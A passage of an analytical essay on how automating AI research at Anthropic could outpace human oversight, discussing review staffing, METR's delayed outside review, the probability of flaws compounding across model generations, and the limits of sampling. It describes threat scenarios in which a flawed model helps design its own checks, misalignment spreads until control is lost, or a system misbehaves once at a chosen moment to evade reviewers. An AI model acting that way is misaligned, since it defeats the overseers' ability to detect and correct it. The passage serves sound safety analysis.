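Some of the employees Anthropic quotes sound like Bainbridge's operators. One had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A third missed colleagues asking each other for small favors, such as help with a script, because each favor created a little "mutual awareness." The payables clerk asks for a similar favor when she takes a question to the person at the next desk. Asking Claude is quicker, but then no colleague hears about the problem. Anthropic chose these few quotations, so they can't show how common such experiences are.

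AI also helps to find flaws. Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it can merge. The company tested this review on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed those bugs. The test covered only known incidents, though, so it doesn't show what flaws Claude might miss in code written by another copy of Claude.

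Anthropic also gave Claude agents a research problem about oversight, asking how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Still, if AI can do useful safety research, a company might find flaws faster with fewer people.

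Errors can pass from one generation of models to the next. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's most extreme scenario, misalignment that starts out rare could become more common and less understood with each model, until people could no longer control the systems. If, for example, each new model has a 5 percent chance of carrying a serious flaw that nobody finds, the chance that at least one of ten generations carries such a flaw is 40 percent. If less thorough human checking raises the chance per model to 10 percent, the chance over ten generations rises to 65 percent. A later check could still find the flaw, unless the flawed model helps to design that check.

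The most advanced models may also get less outside scrutiny. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the recent speedup came from internal models that Anthropic had not released. Customers can't report flaws in a model they haven't used, so only the company's own staff and perhaps a few invited evaluators can notice them.

METR's second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows how slowly outside review can work, even when it works well. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It published this on November 5, nearly four months later. By then Anthropic had trained two more internal models, between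 August and October. The delay did no known harm, and METR may have told Anthropic its view earlier. But if the July models had been dangerous, Anthropic would already have trained their successors by the time the public found out.

### If AI advances too fast for staffing to matter

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on METR's report, uses a naive extrapolation to estimate that AI systems fully capable of building their own successors may be less than a year away. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect within 12 months, but its view changed during the assessment and it was not confident about this. If progress is that fast, the lower rows of the table apply, and adding a hundred reviewers would change very little.

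The volume of work seems to support the same conclusion. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* describes a hypothetical 10,000 AI researchers that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full time could read roughly 100 million words a day, which is about 0.01% of that output. A staff of a hundred could read about 0.001%.

Reading a tiny share of the output can still reveal a recurring problem. If one piece of work in 10,000 has a certain flaw, a random sample of 10,000 pieces has a 63 percent chance of including at least one example, whether the total is a million pieces or a trillion. A sample of 30,000 raises the chance to 95 percent. So the number of skilled reviewers matters even when they read very little of the output. Sampling works only for flaws that a reviewer can recognize in a single piece of work, and it would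 almost certainly miss a system that misbehaves once, at a moment it chooses.

Faster progress also doesn't lower the chance of success in the model if detection and restoration speed up equally. Suppose AI doubles the pace at which damage becomes irreversible, so that μ rises from 0.5 to 1. If people detect and restore at the old pace, the chance of success falls from 71 to 52 percent. If AI also doubles the speed of detection and halves the restoration time, the chance stays at 71 percent.

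Oversight may lag behind the technology. According to the preprint, an automated researcher can score itself on mathematics or coding, but no comparable score exists for honesty. Chan and colleagues add that institutions may keep responding at their old pace while the technology accelerates, though they also note that rapid progress could push governments to act sooner. They recommend that AI companies measure whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, which would help outsiders judge how worried to be.

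### If companies adopt AI slowly enough to learn

Outside AI companies, replacement has been much slower. In July 2026, about 22 percent of US firms told the Census Bureau they used AI, up from 18 percent eight months earlier. The share would reach half of all firms in a little under five years if it kept growing by four percentage points every eight months, or in a little under three if it kept growing by the same proportion. Using AI also doesn't necessarily mean replacing staff, since the survey counts a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has replaced its accountants.

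Slow adoption gives firms time to learn from early adopters' mistakes. A company that reads about Klarna's return to human customer service can keep more of its own staff. Slow adoption also leaves many people who can still do the work without AI, so a company in trouble can hire them. The correlated failure that Christiano feared requires a society that already depends on AI for most of its work, and only about a fifth of firms use AI at all. Anthropic considers a stall in AI progress unlikely, but says a stall would give governments and societies the most time to adapt.

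How much firms learn depends on which failures become visible, and a finance director would not learn to look for premature rebates from any of the reversals so far. *What failure looks like* adds that people who are good at stopping small failures may never experience the medium-sized one that would persuade them to spend money on the larger risk.

Although average adoption is slow, the companies that matter most for this argument, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, automate early because they build the tools. Firms that adopt later will buy the systems these developers produce. A small-town accounting firm that waits until 2030 to try AI agents will have more people who can take bookkeeping back from a flawed agent. But it has no influence over how the developers train their next models, and its caution doesn't give them more staff who might notice the flaw before selling the agent.
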